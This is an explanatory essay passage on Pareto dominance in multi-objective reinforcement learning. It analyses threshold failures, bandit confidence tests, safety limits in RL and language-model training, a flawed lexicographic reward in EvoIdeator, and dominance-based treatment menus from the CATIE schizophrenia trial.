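The agent has to be as fast as possible on average while completing at least 88% of its missions. DI is the best of the nine. (If mixtures are allowed, choosing TI with probability 0.65 and II otherwise averages (0.9025, −13.225), which dominates DI.)

An ordinary learner tends to settle on ID, even with perfect estimates. At planet B, it compares only the return routes. The teleporter's 85% is too low, and the direct route is faster than the indirect one, so it picks the direct route. When choosing a route at planet A, it assumes it will return directly. Only ID then reaches 88%, so it flies out indirectly.

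A dominance filter applied to the learner's own values wouldn't prevent this. At B, the direct route scores (0.9, −7.9) and the indirect one (1, −10), so neither dominates the other. At A, the learner compares (0.9, −19.9), (0.81, −12.61) and (0.765, −6.715), and again none dominates another. It has already discarded the return route that DI needs, so it never compares its choice with the vector that dominates it. Storing sets of vectors, as in the hall with two doors, would keep DI available.

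Ding, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley tested several remedies in *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments*. They ran each method 20 times for 20,000 episodes. Some runs used a constant learning rate of 0.01. In others the rate fell steadily to zero, so that lucky or unlucky episodes late in training had less effect on the estimates.

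The first remedy changes the task reward to −1 for a failed mission. At B, the agent then accounts for the average penalty from the risk on the way out, and calculates that a direct return would add too much further risk. The second, MOSS, keeps statistics on whole episodes, including those that never reach B. In the third, the agent commits to one of the nine policies at the start and learns a value for each.

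The table below shows how many runs ended on the right policy and how many on a dominated one, based on the final policies that Ding and colleagues list and each policy's average scores. The "swapped times" version exchanges the travel times of the outward and return trips, so ID dominates DI.

| Method | Constant rate: right | Constant rate: dominated | Falling rate: right | Falling rate: dominated |
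|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | 1 | 15 | 0 | 20 |
| Penalty for failure | 10 | 7 | 20 | 0 |
| MOSS | 15 | 3 | 20 | 0 |
| MOSS, swapped times | 0 | 17 | 0 | 20 |
| Whole policies | 14 | 3 | 20 | 0 |

Reducing the noise made the ordinary learner settle on the dominated policy every time, so its one success was probably luck. The penalty for failure stopped working when an extra state separated taking the direct route from finding out whether it had failed. The agent then never found DI at either learning rate. MOSS failed with swapped times because it counted exploratory episodes in its statistics. It therefore underestimated how often its chosen policy would reach B and was too cautious on the way back.

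Committing to whole policies worked on every version, and only one run failed when the learning rate fell to zero. But a problem with 20 states and three actions per state has about 3.5 billion policies, so this method is only practical for very small problems.

The same method gives the clearest evidence about noise because it makes no separate decision at B. With a constant learning rate, it still chose the wrong policy in 6 of 20 runs, and 3 of those 6 policies were dominated. In one run, DD's estimated success rate twice rose above 88% after several lucky missions in a row, although its true rate is 81%.

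A rough calculation shows why this happens. With a constant learning rate of 0.01, an estimate is about as accurate as an average over 200 episodes. DI's true success rate is 0.9, so the standard error of its estimate is about 0.02, which is also the distance between its true rate and the threshold. The agent's estimate for DI will fall below the threshold roughly a sixth of the time. Reducing the standard error to half that distance would take an average over about 900 episodes.

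Ding and colleagues also explain why such errors can do much more harm when utility depends on a threshold. With a single reward or a weighted sum, a small error can only make the agent prefer an action that is nearly as good. In their threshold example, an action loses 100 points of utility unless its first score exceeds 8.8 (the paper prints 0.88, but its arithmetic works only with 8.8). An action with scores (8.5, 6) therefore has a utility of −94. If the agent overestimates the first score by 0.5, it calculates a utility of 6 and prefers this action to (10, 5), whose utility is 5.

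### Rejecting an action only when the evidence is clear

Statisticians deal with this problem by giving each estimate a confidence interval, a range that contains the true value with a chosen probability. Much of the theory is about bandits, problems in which the agent repeatedly picks one option and sees a random result. According to *Constrained Pareto Set Identification with Bandit Feedback* (Kone, Kaufmann and Richert, 2025), in 2016 Auer and colleagues gave the first algorithm of this kind for finding a Pareto front with a guaranteed limit on the chance of error.

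If an option has N samples, its interval on each objective extends above and below the average by

h = σ√(2L/N),

where σ measures how much results vary. L grows slowly with the number of options and objectives, and as the permitted chance of error shrinks. The agent rejects **v** in favour of **u** only if the estimated lead of **u** is more than hᵤ + hᵥ on every objective. In other words, the whole interval for **u** must lie above the whole interval for **v**.

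If every interval contains the true value, no such rejection can be wrong. *Multi-Objective Causal Bandits* (2026) proves that, with high probability, its algorithm never eliminates a non-dominated option and, after enough samples, eliminates every dominated option, including those dominated only by a mixture of other options.

The number of samples depends mostly on the smallest lead. Suppose both options have N samples. The estimated lead can fall short of the true lead g by up to 2h, and it must still exceed 2h, so the agent is sure to reject **v** once g is more than 4h. This means that N must be more than

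32σ²L/g².

Halving the lead therefore quadruples the number of samples needed. For the option we added to the treasure problem, g is 0.5. If σ is 1 and we allow a 5% chance that any of the 22 intervals is wrong, L is about 6.8, and the agent needs about 870 samples of each option. With a lead of 0.05, it would need about 87,000. These numbers are for a single test at the end, and an agent that tests repeatedly as it learns needs somewhat wider intervals.

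When two options tie on an objective, g is zero, and no number of samples is enough to reject one in favour of the other. The vase-breaking route b ties with a on the task, so if the shortcut c is closed, the test can't be relied on to reject b, however harmful breaking the vase is. The bandit literature usually measures an option's distance from the Pareto front as the smallest amount that, added to all its scores, would make it look non-dominated. By this measure, b is 2 from the front when c is open, because c scores 2 higher on the task and 3 higher on safety, but its distance is 0 when c is closed.

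A designer could solve this by accepting a small loss on the task. The agent would reject **v** if **u** is clearly safer and **u**'s task score is clearly no more than, say, 0.1 below **v**'s. This rule rejects the vase-breaking route after a finite number of samples. It also rejects the route that breaks a vase to gain 0.01 on the task, which ordinary dominance keeps. But the designer must judge how much task performance to give up for safety, and the losses can add up if the agent rejects one action in favour of a second and then the second in favour of a third.

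Kone and colleagues add limits on the average scores, such as a minimum level of safety. Their algorithm searches for the non-dominated options among those that meet the limits. For each option it rejects, it reports whether the option breaks a limit or is dominated by one that meets the limits.

1. Sample every option once.
2. Compute the averages and intervals, and classify each option as it now appears.
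3. Stop if the intervals confirm every classification.
4. Otherwise, find an option whose classification is most in doubt, and the rival that comes closest to dominating it and may still meet the limits.
5. Sample both, and return to step 2.

Kone and colleagues show that finding all the permitted options before comparing them can take arbitrarily many more samples than their algorithm, which can reject an option either for breaking the safety limit or for being dominated, whichever is easier to establish. Suppose the safety limit is −4 and a route scores (8, −4.01). The route breaks the limit by only 0.01, but the courier's route a (10, 0) dominates it by at least 2 on each objective. Since the number of samples needed grows with one over the square of the difference, checking the limit takes roughly 40,000 times as many samples as establishing dominance. They also prove that, for some problems,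 no algorithm with the same reliability can use far fewer samples than theirs.

When the number of samples is fixed in advance, the agent can't keep sampling until the intervals separate. For this case, in *Bandit Pareto Set Identification*, Kone, Kaufmann and Richert (2023) estimate how hard each option is to classify and eliminate options in stages. The chance of ending with the wrong Pareto front falls exponentially with the number of samples. *Efficient Multi-objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-exploration Bandits* (2026) uses the same approach to choose prompts.

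### Trying actions that look dominated

As in the example of the hall with two doors, the agent has to keep trying actions that currently fail the test, mainly because it can't correct an underestimate of an action it has stopped taking. Overestimates are easier to correct, since the agent will probably take the action and see worse results than it expected.

*Information-Theoretic Analysis of Multi-Objective Bandits* (2026) studies a learner that draws one plausible set of values, given the results so far, and picks at random among the options that are non-dominated under those values. An option that currently looks dominated can still be chosen if it could plausibly be on the Pareto front. One version also deliberately samples informative options, which makes it more demanding to run. Another weighs the chance of choosing a dominated option against the expected information about the front.

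The Space Traders agents used softmax-t, which ranks actions by how many others they beat under the agent's decision rule and gives those with more wins a higher chance of selection. A temperature setting controls how strongly the wins count, and Ding and colleagues lowered it from 10 to 2 during training. If the chance of selection is proportional to exp(n/temperature), where n is the number of wins, three actions with 2, 1 and 0 wins have chances of 37%, 33% and 30% at the start of training. At the end, the chances are 51%, 31% and 19%, so the agent still often tries the action it ranks lowest.

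The same idea works with dominance. Among the courier's four routes, a dominates two others, c dominates one, and b and d dominate none. At a temperature of 1, the robot would take a 61% of the time, c 22%, and b and d about 8% each. Rescaling an objective wouldn't change these chances. But counting dominated routes gives b and d the same chance, even though trying d only wastes time and trying b breaks a vase.

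Where mistakes do damage, the agent also needs a limit on what it may try. The algorithm of Kone and colleagues guarantees the limits only for its final recommendation. In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) study learners that must respect limits on average harm throughout training. A learner that uses only policies already known to be safe may not collect enough data to find the best safe ones.

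Where it is uncertain, their algorithm uses high estimates of reward, so that it explores, and high estimates of harm, so that it avoids policies that might break the limits. As it collects data, it can safely allow more policies. They prove that, with high probability, every policy used during training meets the limits, and that the remaining loss shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of episodes.

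The main guarantee requires the designer to supply a policy known to be safe by some margin, and to know how much harm it does. For a self-driving car, the policy could be a cautious controller with strict speed limits. If the designer has a safe policy but doesn't know its harm, the algorithm can estimate the harm cautiously and still stay within the safety limits. If the designer knows neither, the algorithm may break the safety limits while it searches for a safe policy, but the total violation stays below a fixed bound however long training lasts.

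## Safety limits and priority rewards in larger learning systems

Working out every value vector to see which options dominate others is possible in small environments, but not for a robot or language model that runs on a large neural network. Published comparisons usually give each policy's average reward and average harm, though, which is enough to check whether one reported policy dominates another. The check misses better policies that nobody trained, so a policy that passes may still be dominated.

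### How the penalty disappears

Most safe reinforcement learning methods maximise reward while keeping average harm, usually called cost, below a limit d. During training, the program maximises reward − λ × cost, where λ is a penalty weight called the Lagrange multiplier. It adjusts this weight as it learns. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual rule:

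λ ← max(0, λ + α(C − d))

where C is the measured average cost and α is a step size. The weight grows while the cost is above the limit and shrinks while it is below.

Suppose d is 25, α is 0.01 and λ has reached 1. If the cost falls to 20 and stays there, each update lowers λ by 0.05, so it reaches zero after 20 updates. The program then maximises reward alone, and reducing the cost from 20 to 5 would not improve its objective. The penalty returns only if the cost rises above 25. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) recorded the same rise and fall in λ while training a language model.

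When more reward always requires more harm, training should settle with harm at the limit and λ above zero. The final policy maximises reward minus λ times harm, so no other policy dominates it. But if the limit is loose enough that the policy with the highest reward already meets it, λ is zero and the penalty vanishes. Two policies with equal reward then tie even if one does more harm, as the courier's routes a and b did.

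In practice, training may not settle. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that for a fixed policy the best multiplier jumps from zero to its maximum as the cost crosses the limit, and that gradual updates can oscillate. Their method applies a penalty earlier. It adds the ordinary average cost to a second average that gives more weight to high-reward episodes, and applies the penalty whenever the sum exceeds the limit. If high-reward episodes are no more harmful than the rest, the two averages are equal and the penalty starts when the average cost reaches half the limit, or 12.5 in the example. Below that point, the agent again has no incentive to reduce harm.

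Yu and colleagues tested the method on HASARD, the benchmark for agents that act on camera-like images. In 6 of 18 settings, their agent met the cost limit and earned a higher average reward than the human baseline. In 4 of those 6, it also had a lower average cost, so it strictly dominated the baseline.

### LexiSafe

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LexiSafe*, rank safety above reward in a system that learns only from stored records, so it never has to try a dangerous action. The program first estimates each recorded action's advantage, which is how much more reward or cost it leads to than is usual for that state. It then trains one policy network in two phases:

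1. The network imitates the recorded actions, with more weight on those that lead to less cost than usual. The weight is exp(−βAᶜ), where Aᶜ is the cost advantage and β is a constant.
2. The same network goes on imitating, now with weights of exp(βAʳ − λAᶜ), where Aʳ is the reward advantage. The multiplier λ follows the rule above.

LexiSafe's first phase reduces safety cost as far as it can, but the final policy only has to keep cost within a limit. LexiSafe defines the best policy as the one with the highest reward among those that meet this limit, so it limits harm rather than giving safety strict priority over reward. The published algorithm alternates the phases at every step, so it keeps training the policy partly to reduce cost. The paper also allows the phases to run one after the other, in which case training to reduce cost ends before the last phase.

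Yang and colleagues compared LexiSafe with five other methods on 12 simulated robot tasks, using 250 test episodes per task. They divided each cost by the limit, so any cost below 1 counts as safe, and they write that its "exact magnitude below 1 is not relevant to feasibility". LexiSafe met the limit on all 12 tasks and had the highest reward of any safe method, or tied for it, on nine. The table gives reward and cost for six tasks on which another method had almost the same reward as LexiSafe and a much lower cost.

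| Task | LexiSafe | Alternative | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetahVel | 0.97, 0.69 | 0.97, 0.10 | LSPC-O |
| AntVel | 0.98, 0.73 | 0.98, 0.29 | BC-Safe |
| Walker2dVel | 0.78, 0.40 | 0.79, 0.04 | BC-Safe |
| CarCircle | 0.71, 0.58 | 0.72, 0.04 | LSPC-O |
| HopperVel | 0.70, 0.50 | 0.69, 0.00 | LSPC-O |
| CarRun | 0.98, 0.85 | 0.97, 0.13 | LSPC-O |

On the first four tasks, the alternative dominates LexiSafe's policy. On the last two, LexiSafe avoids being dominated only because its reward is 0.01 higher, much as the courier route that breaks a vase avoids it only by being slightly faster. The paper's table doesn't make this clear because it highlights every safe method within 0.05 of the best safe reward in the same way.

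The reward gaps of 0.01 are probably too small to mean anything, but the cost gaps are large. The first two rows look like the ties that a harm limit allows, at least to two decimal places. In the next two, the alternative meets the limit and has a higher reward, so a program that maximised reward exactly would have chosen it. Either LexiSafe's training fell slightly short or the reward gap is due to chance. A further test would be to keep training these policies with a small fixed penalty on cost and see whether the reward drops.

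LexiSafe does better in other comparisons. Its policies dominate BC-Safe's on six tasks, and over all 12 tasks it averages 0.69 for reward and 0.56 for cost, against 0.63 and 0.20 for LSPC-O, so neither dominates. (These averages come from the individual tasks. The averages printed for BC-Safe don't match its rows.)

In a driving simulator, Yang and colleagues also ranked two kinds of harm, crashes and speeding. Whichever harm they ranked first, the program brought it below its limit, then did the same for the other, and then raised the reward. For comparison, they trained an agent on a weighted sum with crash weights from 10 to 5,000, and none of these settings met the limits reliably. Their method needs records with enough safe behaviour to imitate.

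Under a strict priority order, an agent keeps trying to reduce harm even when a safety limit would already be met. Skalse and colleagues trained three such agents with neural networks and compared them with agents that had safety limits. On a cart-and-pole balancing task, two of the priority agents were safer than the others but earned less reward, so neither approach dominated. On a gridworld, the same two were about as safe as two of the limit-based agents and earned more reward. They dominated a third limit-based agent, which did badly on both safety and reward. The third priority agent was the safest of all but earned no reward.

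In *Safety embedding*, Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues turn a priority order into a permanent penalty. They train a driving agent to put safety before the task, record the final weights on safety and the task, and use them to build a single reward for training new agents. Because the weight on safety is fixed and positive, it can't shrink as later agents improve. But the recorded weights come from multipliers that rise and fall during training, so they may depend on when training stops. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues therefore propose repeating the process from different random starts and checking that the weights agree.

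### Safety first or dominance first

A designer may want to impose a harm limit and also compare policies on several rewards. In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Li and colleagues describe learners that stay within their limits throughout training. They call a policy safe Pareto optimal if it meets every limit and no other policy that meets them all dominates it. The comparison uses only the rewards, so harm affects only whether a policy meets the limits.

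Suppose a courier has four policies, scored on letters delivered and energy saved, and the harm limit is 4.

| Policy | Letters | Energy saved | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| Q | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| R | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| S | 7 | 5 | 0 |

If the designer first removes policies that are dominated on the two rewards, only P remains, because it is best on both. The harm limit then removes P, and nothing is left. If the designer applies the limit first, Q, R and S remain. Q dominates S on the rewards, so Q and R are left. Li and colleagues therefore warn that removing unsafe policies from an ordinary Pareto front doesn't generally give the right set. The same problem arose when the trolley blocked the courier's path.

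Applying the limit first avoids this, but it still discards S, the only harmless policy. S delivers one letter fewer than Q but does 3 units less harm, a tradeoff many people would accept.

A designer can keep S by counting low harm as a third score. None of the four policies then dominates another, and the limit removes only P. The order of the two steps also stops mattering. Suppose a policy **v** meets the limit and **u** dominates it on all three scores. Then **u** does no more harm than **v**, so **u** meets the limit too. An unsafe policy can therefore never eliminate a safe one. (This works only if the limit applies to one of the scores being compared. A limit on the worst tenth of episodes, for example, would need its own score.)

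Li and colleagues object to treating safety only as an extra objective, because whether the result is safe then depends on the weight someone gives safety. That is a good reason to keep the safety limit, but their definition allows any number of rewards, so low harm could also be one of them. They prove that a smooth version of Chebyshev distance can reach every safe Pareto optimal policy if the designer varies the weights and policies may randomise. If low harm were one of the rewards, those policies would include S.

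### A language model under a harm limit

Safe RLHF applies a harm limit to language models. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared it with other ways of training Mistral-7B, a small open model. These are some of the average scores on the PKU-SafeRLHF data set; higher scores are better.

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|---|
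| Starting model | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68% |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 80% |
| GAPO | 7.48 | 7.92 | 84% |

MGDA and GAPO both strictly dominate Safe RLHF on two data sets. Safe RLHF made the model much more helpful but barely changed its harmlessness, which would happen if the penalty vanished. The limit requires a cost of zero or less, so if the harmlessness score is the negative of the cost, the starting model already met the limit on average.

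The evidence is indirect, though, because final scores don't show how the multiplier changed during training. Li, Zhang and colleagues criticise Safe RLHF for often making models harmless but unhelpful, but that did not happen here. They also describe it as complex and less stable than ordinary training. They were testing it against their own method. Safe RLHF did much better on safety in the experiments by Chittepu and colleagues, so the results depend on the set-up.

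MGDA and GAPO set no safety limit. At each step, they calculate each objective's gradient, the direction of change in the network that improves that objective fastest. They then combine the gradients into a direction that improves every objective. A small enough step therefore produces a model that strictly dominates the previous one. Training stops only when no small change can improve every objective, although a very different model might still do so.

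MGDA and GAPO divide improvement between the objectives differently. Suppose the helpfulness gradient is (1, 0) and the harmlessness gradient is (0, 2). MGDA takes the shortest weighted average of the two, (0.8, 0.4), which improves both objectives at a rate of 0.8. GAPO first scales the gradients to the same length and gets (0.5, 0.5), which improves helpfulness at a rate of 0.5 and harmlessness at a rate of 1. GAPO's scaling favours the objective with more room to improve, which may explain its higher harmlessness score.

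### A reward that favours dominated outputs

The harm limits and priority rules described so far can let a dominated option tie with a better one. The reward in *EvoIdeator* (2026), as published, ranks some dominated outputs above the outputs that dominate them.

EvoIdeator trains a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to propose research ideas. A second model judges each idea against nine yes-or-no checks. Five are primary: grounding in earlier work, feasibility, a clear problem, treatment of risks, and method. Four are secondary: layout, writing, innovation and length. If an idea passes p primary and s secondary checks, then

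reward = p if p is at least 4

reward = p + s otherwise.

The paper calls this a lexicographic reward. It is meant to give the model credit for everything early in training and then concentrate on the primary checks. But the model loses the secondary points when it passes its fourth primary check, and nothing replaces them.

| Primary passes | Secondary passes | Published reward | 5p + s |
|---|---|---|---|
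| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 19 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 20 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 24 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 29 |

Suppose one idea passes three primary checks and all four secondary ones. A second idea passes the same seven checks and one more primary check, so it dominates the first. But the first earns a reward of 7, while the second earns 4 and an idea that passes all nine checks earns 5. The highest reward goes to ideas that fail exactly two primary checks.

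In the last column, p is multiplied by 5 to fix this. Since there are only four secondary checks, one primary pass is then worth more than all of them together, and every additional pass of either kind raises the reward.

With so few checks, a designer can test a reward on every combination of passes before training. There are 2,304 ways to add one pass to those an idea already has. A reward that respected dominance would rise in every case, but the published reward falls in 220 and stays the same in 272.

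The drop matters because training compares each attempt with the average of eight attempts at the same prompt. If four attempts earned 7 and the four that dominated them earned 4, the average would be 5.5. Training would then make the dominated outputs more likely and the better ones less likely. (In fact each attempt includes a draft and a revision, and the program adds their rewards, but the comparison works in the same way.)

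The paper's explanation describes the same switch as its formula, so a misprint seems unlikely. But the paper doesn't link to any code, so the training run may have used a different version of the formula.

After one round of feedback, the trained model passed an average of about 3.2 primary checks, compared with 2.7 for the untrained one. It improved, but its average ended close to the point where a further primary pass lowers the reward. We can't tell whether ideas cluster at three passes, because the paper gives only averages and a different model judged these results from the one used in training.

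The trained model also met the length requirement only 18% of the time, down from 33% for the untrained model. *EvoIdeator* attributes the trained model's weakness on length and innovation to the priority given to scientific rigour. That can be only part of the explanation, because the published reward gives secondary checks full credit until the model passes a fourth primary check.

### Training on dominance itself

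Other methods use dominance to choose what a language model learns from. *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (2025) starts with pairs of responses in which each response is better on a different objective, such as one that is more helpful and one that is less harmful. The method generates new responses, has the model criticise and revise them for each objective, and keeps only those that beat both originals on every objective. If the originals score (8, 2) and (3, 9), a new response must score above 8 on the first objective and above 9 on the second. This filter is stricter than dominance. It would reject a response scoring (9, 9), which dominates both originals but ties the second original on the second objective.

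*ParetoHqD* (2025) fine-tunes models on responses selected for their closeness to the Pareto front. It reports that all but one of the comparison methods produced broken or very short text in more than 30% of responses, and attributes this to weighted sums teaching conflicting patterns. The exception, MODPO, covered the front less well.

*GPDPO* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recovers information that an earlier training method discards. For each prompt, the model writes four responses. The earlier method ignores any response that is above the group's average on one score and below it on another, because the scores pull training in opposite directions. But an ignored response may still dominate another response or be dominated by one. Xu and colleagues found that this was true of 88% of ignored responses with two scores and 87% with three. Their method turns each such relation into a training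 pair and makes the dominating response more likely relative to the other.

The method was tested on tool calls, in which a model has to call the right function with the right arguments, but not on helpfulness and harmlessness. It did better than the three methods it was compared with.

Their scores show how a questionable objective can affect which response dominates. One score rewards longer written reasoning, up to 512 words. If two responses make the same correct call, the one with 500 words of reasoning dominates the one with 100, so training favours it even if the extra words add nothing useful.

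*Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) applies Pareto dominance to computer code, treating each test as an objective. One program ranks above another if it passes every test the other passes and at least one more. If one program passes only the first nine of ten tests and another passes only the tenth, neither ranks above the other. In one version of the method, the model learns nothing from a group of programs in which none ranks above another.

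How often this happens depends on the number of tests. If every program had an even chance on each test, independently, the chance that one of two programs dominates the other would be

2 × [(3/4)ⁿ − (1/2)ⁿ]

for n tests. This is 63% for two tests, 41% for five and 11% for ten. Real tests are seldom independent, because a correct program passes all of them and dominates any program that fails one. Helpfulness and harmlessness are only two scores, so dominance should be common enough there to provide plenty of training pairs, provided that the scoring models are accurate.

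## Ruling out dominated treatments with clinical trial data

The agents in earlier sections reject some actions and then choose among the rest. In medicine, software can stop after the first step and leave the choice among the remaining treatments to the doctor and patient. This is suitable because patients differ in how much weight gain they would accept for fewer symptoms, and nobody analysing trial records can know a future patient's preference.

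### A schizophrenia trial with several outcomes

*Linear Fitted-Q Iteration with Multiple Reward Functions* (Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy, 2012) uses records from CATIE, an 18-month trial of antipsychotic drugs. In the first phase, the trial randomly assigned most patients to olanzapine, risperidone, quetiapine, ziprasidone or perphenazine. Patients could later switch drugs and enter a second phase. Those who switched because of side effects received one of four drugs at random. Those whose symptoms hadn't improved enough had a 50% chance of receiving clozapine, which is effective but more toxic, and otherwise received one of three other drugs.

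The two main objectives were fewer psychotic symptoms and a lower body mass index (BMI), since many of these drugs cause weight gain. Both are scored as percentiles, and higher scores are better. A BMI score of 60, for instance, means the patient has a lower BMI than 60% of patients had at the start of the trial.

The method gives BMI a weight of δ and symptoms a weight of 1 − δ, and finds the best drug for every δ from 0 to 1. It works backwards:

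1. Use the second-phase records to predict each score from the drug and the patient's condition.
2. For each δ, find the second-phase drug with the highest weighted prediction.
3. Assume that patients will take that drug if they reach the second phase, and predict the results of each first-phase drug.
4. For each δ, find the best first-phase drug.

In the last phase, each drug's weighted score is a straight line in δ, so the best available score bends only where the best drug changes. Everything is linear between bends, so the program needs to fit its predictions only at the bends, even though δ can take infinitely many values.

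Lizotte and colleagues give an example with four treatments that score (0.8, 0.2), (0.5, 0.6), (0.2, 0.7) and (0.3, 0.4). The first is best when δ is below 0.43, the second between 0.43 and 0.75, and the third above 0.75, while the fourth is never best. A doctor would see these ranges instead of a single recommendation. If a patient's preferences fall near a boundary, the two treatments are about equally good, and the choice could depend on cost or the dosing schedule.

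### Drugs that are best under no weighting

Lizotte and colleagues call a drug globally dominated if it isn't the best choice for any patient under any weighting of the outcomes. A hospital could use this test when deciding which drugs to stock. Lizotte and colleagues ran the test with two outcomes, and again with quality of life as a third.

| Phase | Options | Rejected, two outcomes | Rejected, three outcomes |
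|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | perphenazine, quetiapine | none |
| Second, after side effects | 4 | quetiapine | quetiapine |
| Second, after poor symptom control | 2 | none | none |

Adding a third outcome cannot increase the number of rejections, because giving it zero weight brings back the two-outcome analysis. Both first-phase rejections therefore depended on leaving out quality of life, much as the courier robot rejected creeping only because nobody had listed the sleeping baby. The test for a particular patient is stricter: with all three outcomes, only olanzapine and ziprasidone were best under at least one weighting in the first phase for a patient with median symptoms.

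This test rejects more treatments than Pareto dominance does. Lizotte and Laber (2016), in *Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes for Data-Driven Decision Support*, compare the two tests on treatments that score (1, 9), (9, 1), (4.9, 4.9) and (4.6, 4.6). Under any weighting, one of the first two treatments scores at least 5, so the weighting test rejects both moderate treatments. Pareto dominance rejects only the fourth. The third is in the same position as the mine owner's third site, and a patient may well prefer it to either extreme. In CATIE, olanzapine tended to do best on symptoms and ziprasidone on weight, and for many patients these two eliminated every drug in between.

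The weighting test also assumes that δ stays the same throughout treatment, but a patient who has lived with severe side effects for six months may care more about them in the second phase.

### Leaving later choices open

Lizotte and Laber drop both assumptions. Their software returns a menu of drugs for each patient in each phase, and the patient may choose freely from it. Milani Fard and Pineau (2014) introduced such menus in *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes*, where they used a single reward and kept the nearly optimal actions.

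As in the hall with two doors, each first-phase option then has several value vectors, one for each way of choosing from the second-phase menus. For patients who switched because of side effects, there were more than 10¹²⁴ ways to pick one drug per patient. Most of these plans follow no sensible pattern. For example, a plan might switch back and forth between two drugs as symptoms get steadily worse. Lizotte and Laber keep only the plans that would be optimal for some single score under their linear prediction model, which leaves 1,213.

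For patients with poor symptom control, the same step cuts the number of plans from 1,048,576 to 98. These patients had two options, clozapine or another drug. Since 1,048,576 is 2²⁰, both options must have remained available for 20 patients.

The software can then reject first-phase drugs by either of two rules. The lenient rule keeps a drug if at least one later plan gives it a non-dominated value vector. This rule kept the right-hand door in the robot example. The strict rule keeps a drug only if every later plan gives it a non-dominated value vector. It would reject the right-hand door, because the robot's total would be dominated if it later chose to walk. The strict rule can also reject every drug, since two drugs may each have some later plan that the other beats. The lenient rule always keeps at least one drug, but a patient who chooses freely among the drugs it keeps at each phase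 can still end up with a dominated sequence.

Both methods compare only average results. Lizotte and Laber's method allows for more kinds of preference than the earlier one, but its menus can still omit the best drug for a patient who has non-linear preferences and cares about their own outcome.

### Differences too small to matter

Lizotte and Laber criticize Pareto dominance for two reasons. It rejects a drug that is worse than another by a clinically meaningless amount, even though the rejected drug may be cheaper or suit a patient allergic to the other. It also keeps a drug that is slightly better on one outcome and much worse on another, just as it keeps the courier route that gains 0.01 task points but breaks a vase.

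Their first remedy, practical domination, uses a margin Δ for each outcome. It rejects a drug if some alternative is more than Δ better on one outcome and no more than Δ worse on any. But this relation isn't transitive. Suppose Δ is 0.5 for both outcomes and three drugs score (4.9, 4.9), (3, 5.2) and (1.8, 5.6). The first eliminates the second and the second eliminates the third, but the first doesn't eliminate the third, which is 0.7 better on the second outcome. The test therefore keeps both the first and third drugs when they are the only options, but keeps only the first when the second is added.

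The stronger version rejects a drug only if another drug is at least as good on every outcome and better by more than Δ on at least one. This relation is transitive, but it does not rule out drugs with bad trade-offs. Lizotte and Laber suggest keeping those drugs among the options, with a warning.

### How many drugs remained

They applied these rules to 1,460 CATIE patients, with symptoms and BMI as the outcomes and a margin of 2.5 percentile points. The table covers the five drugs given in the first phase of the trial.

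| Rule | Mean number left | Share removed | Patients losing at least one drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best under some fixed weighting | 2.26 | 55% | 100% |
| Pareto dominance, lenient | 4.14 | 17% | 68% |
| Strong practical domination, lenient, without warned drugs | 4.30 | 14% | 55% |
| Strong practical domination, strict | 2.56 | 49% | 100% |

Pareto dominance ruled out none of the five drugs for about a third of patients. Lizotte and Laber argue that if two rules are both acceptable for an application, the one that leaves more choice is better. That is reasonable if the aim is to avoid imposing someone else's trade-off, but a doctor left with four of the five drugs still has most of the decision to make. The doctor would probably learn more from the predicted outcomes, which the software can also display.

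The strict rule rejects any drug that could turn out to be a mistake after some permitted later choice. This removes almost half the drugs without assuming a fixed weighting.

### Uncertain effects

CATIE assigned drugs at random, so its data are better evidence of the drugs' effects than ordinary medical records. But the menus depend on estimates, and neither paper adjusts them for sampling error. Lizotte and colleagues also did not correct for bias from missing data.

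*Set-valued dynamic treatment regimes for competing outcomes* (Laber, Lizotte and Ferguson, 2012) used an earlier version of the menu method to compare olanzapine with the other drugs for 295 patients who had switched because of side effects. Its rule was much like practical domination, with a margin of 5 points. For a patient with median scores, olanzapine was about 6.5 points better on symptoms and 8 points worse on weight, so the rule kept both options, as it did for every other patient in this group.

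The standard error of the symptom difference was about 3.4 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0 to 13. If the true difference is below 5, the rule should reject olanzapine for the median patient. (The paper prints a p-value of 0.0054 for this effect, but the estimate and its standard error give about 0.054.)

The results were even less certain for the 56 patients with poor symptom control. The rule recommended clozapine alone for most of them and kept both options for roughly the leanest quarter. This split depends on clozapine having a worse effect on weight in leaner patients, and the estimate of that difference was only slightly larger than its standard error.

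A test based on confidence intervals, like those for bandits, would probably reject very little here, because a finished trial can't collect more samples.

Laber and colleagues also analysed a depression trial, using 336 patients who had received the drug nefazodone either alone or with cognitive behavioural therapy. The outcomes were depression and physical functioning. The menus recommended the drug alone for only five patients, which fits the trial's original finding that the combination worked best. Therapy required up to two clinic visits a week, a burden that neither outcome measured but that patients could consider when both options remained on the menu.

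### Does a menu lead to better choices?

Laber and colleagues tested this with simulated patients whose treatment effects varied. When 80% of patients had a single best treatment, a doctor who always made the worst choice from the menu did better than one who chose from all the treatments and was right 75% of the time. When only 10% had a single best treatment, the menus ruled out few treatments and this advantage disappeared. Combining the outcomes with slightly wrong weights could be almost as bad as always choosing the worst treatment on the menu. The simulated outcomes had no noise, so the results show the benefit of rejection when the effects are easy to estimate.

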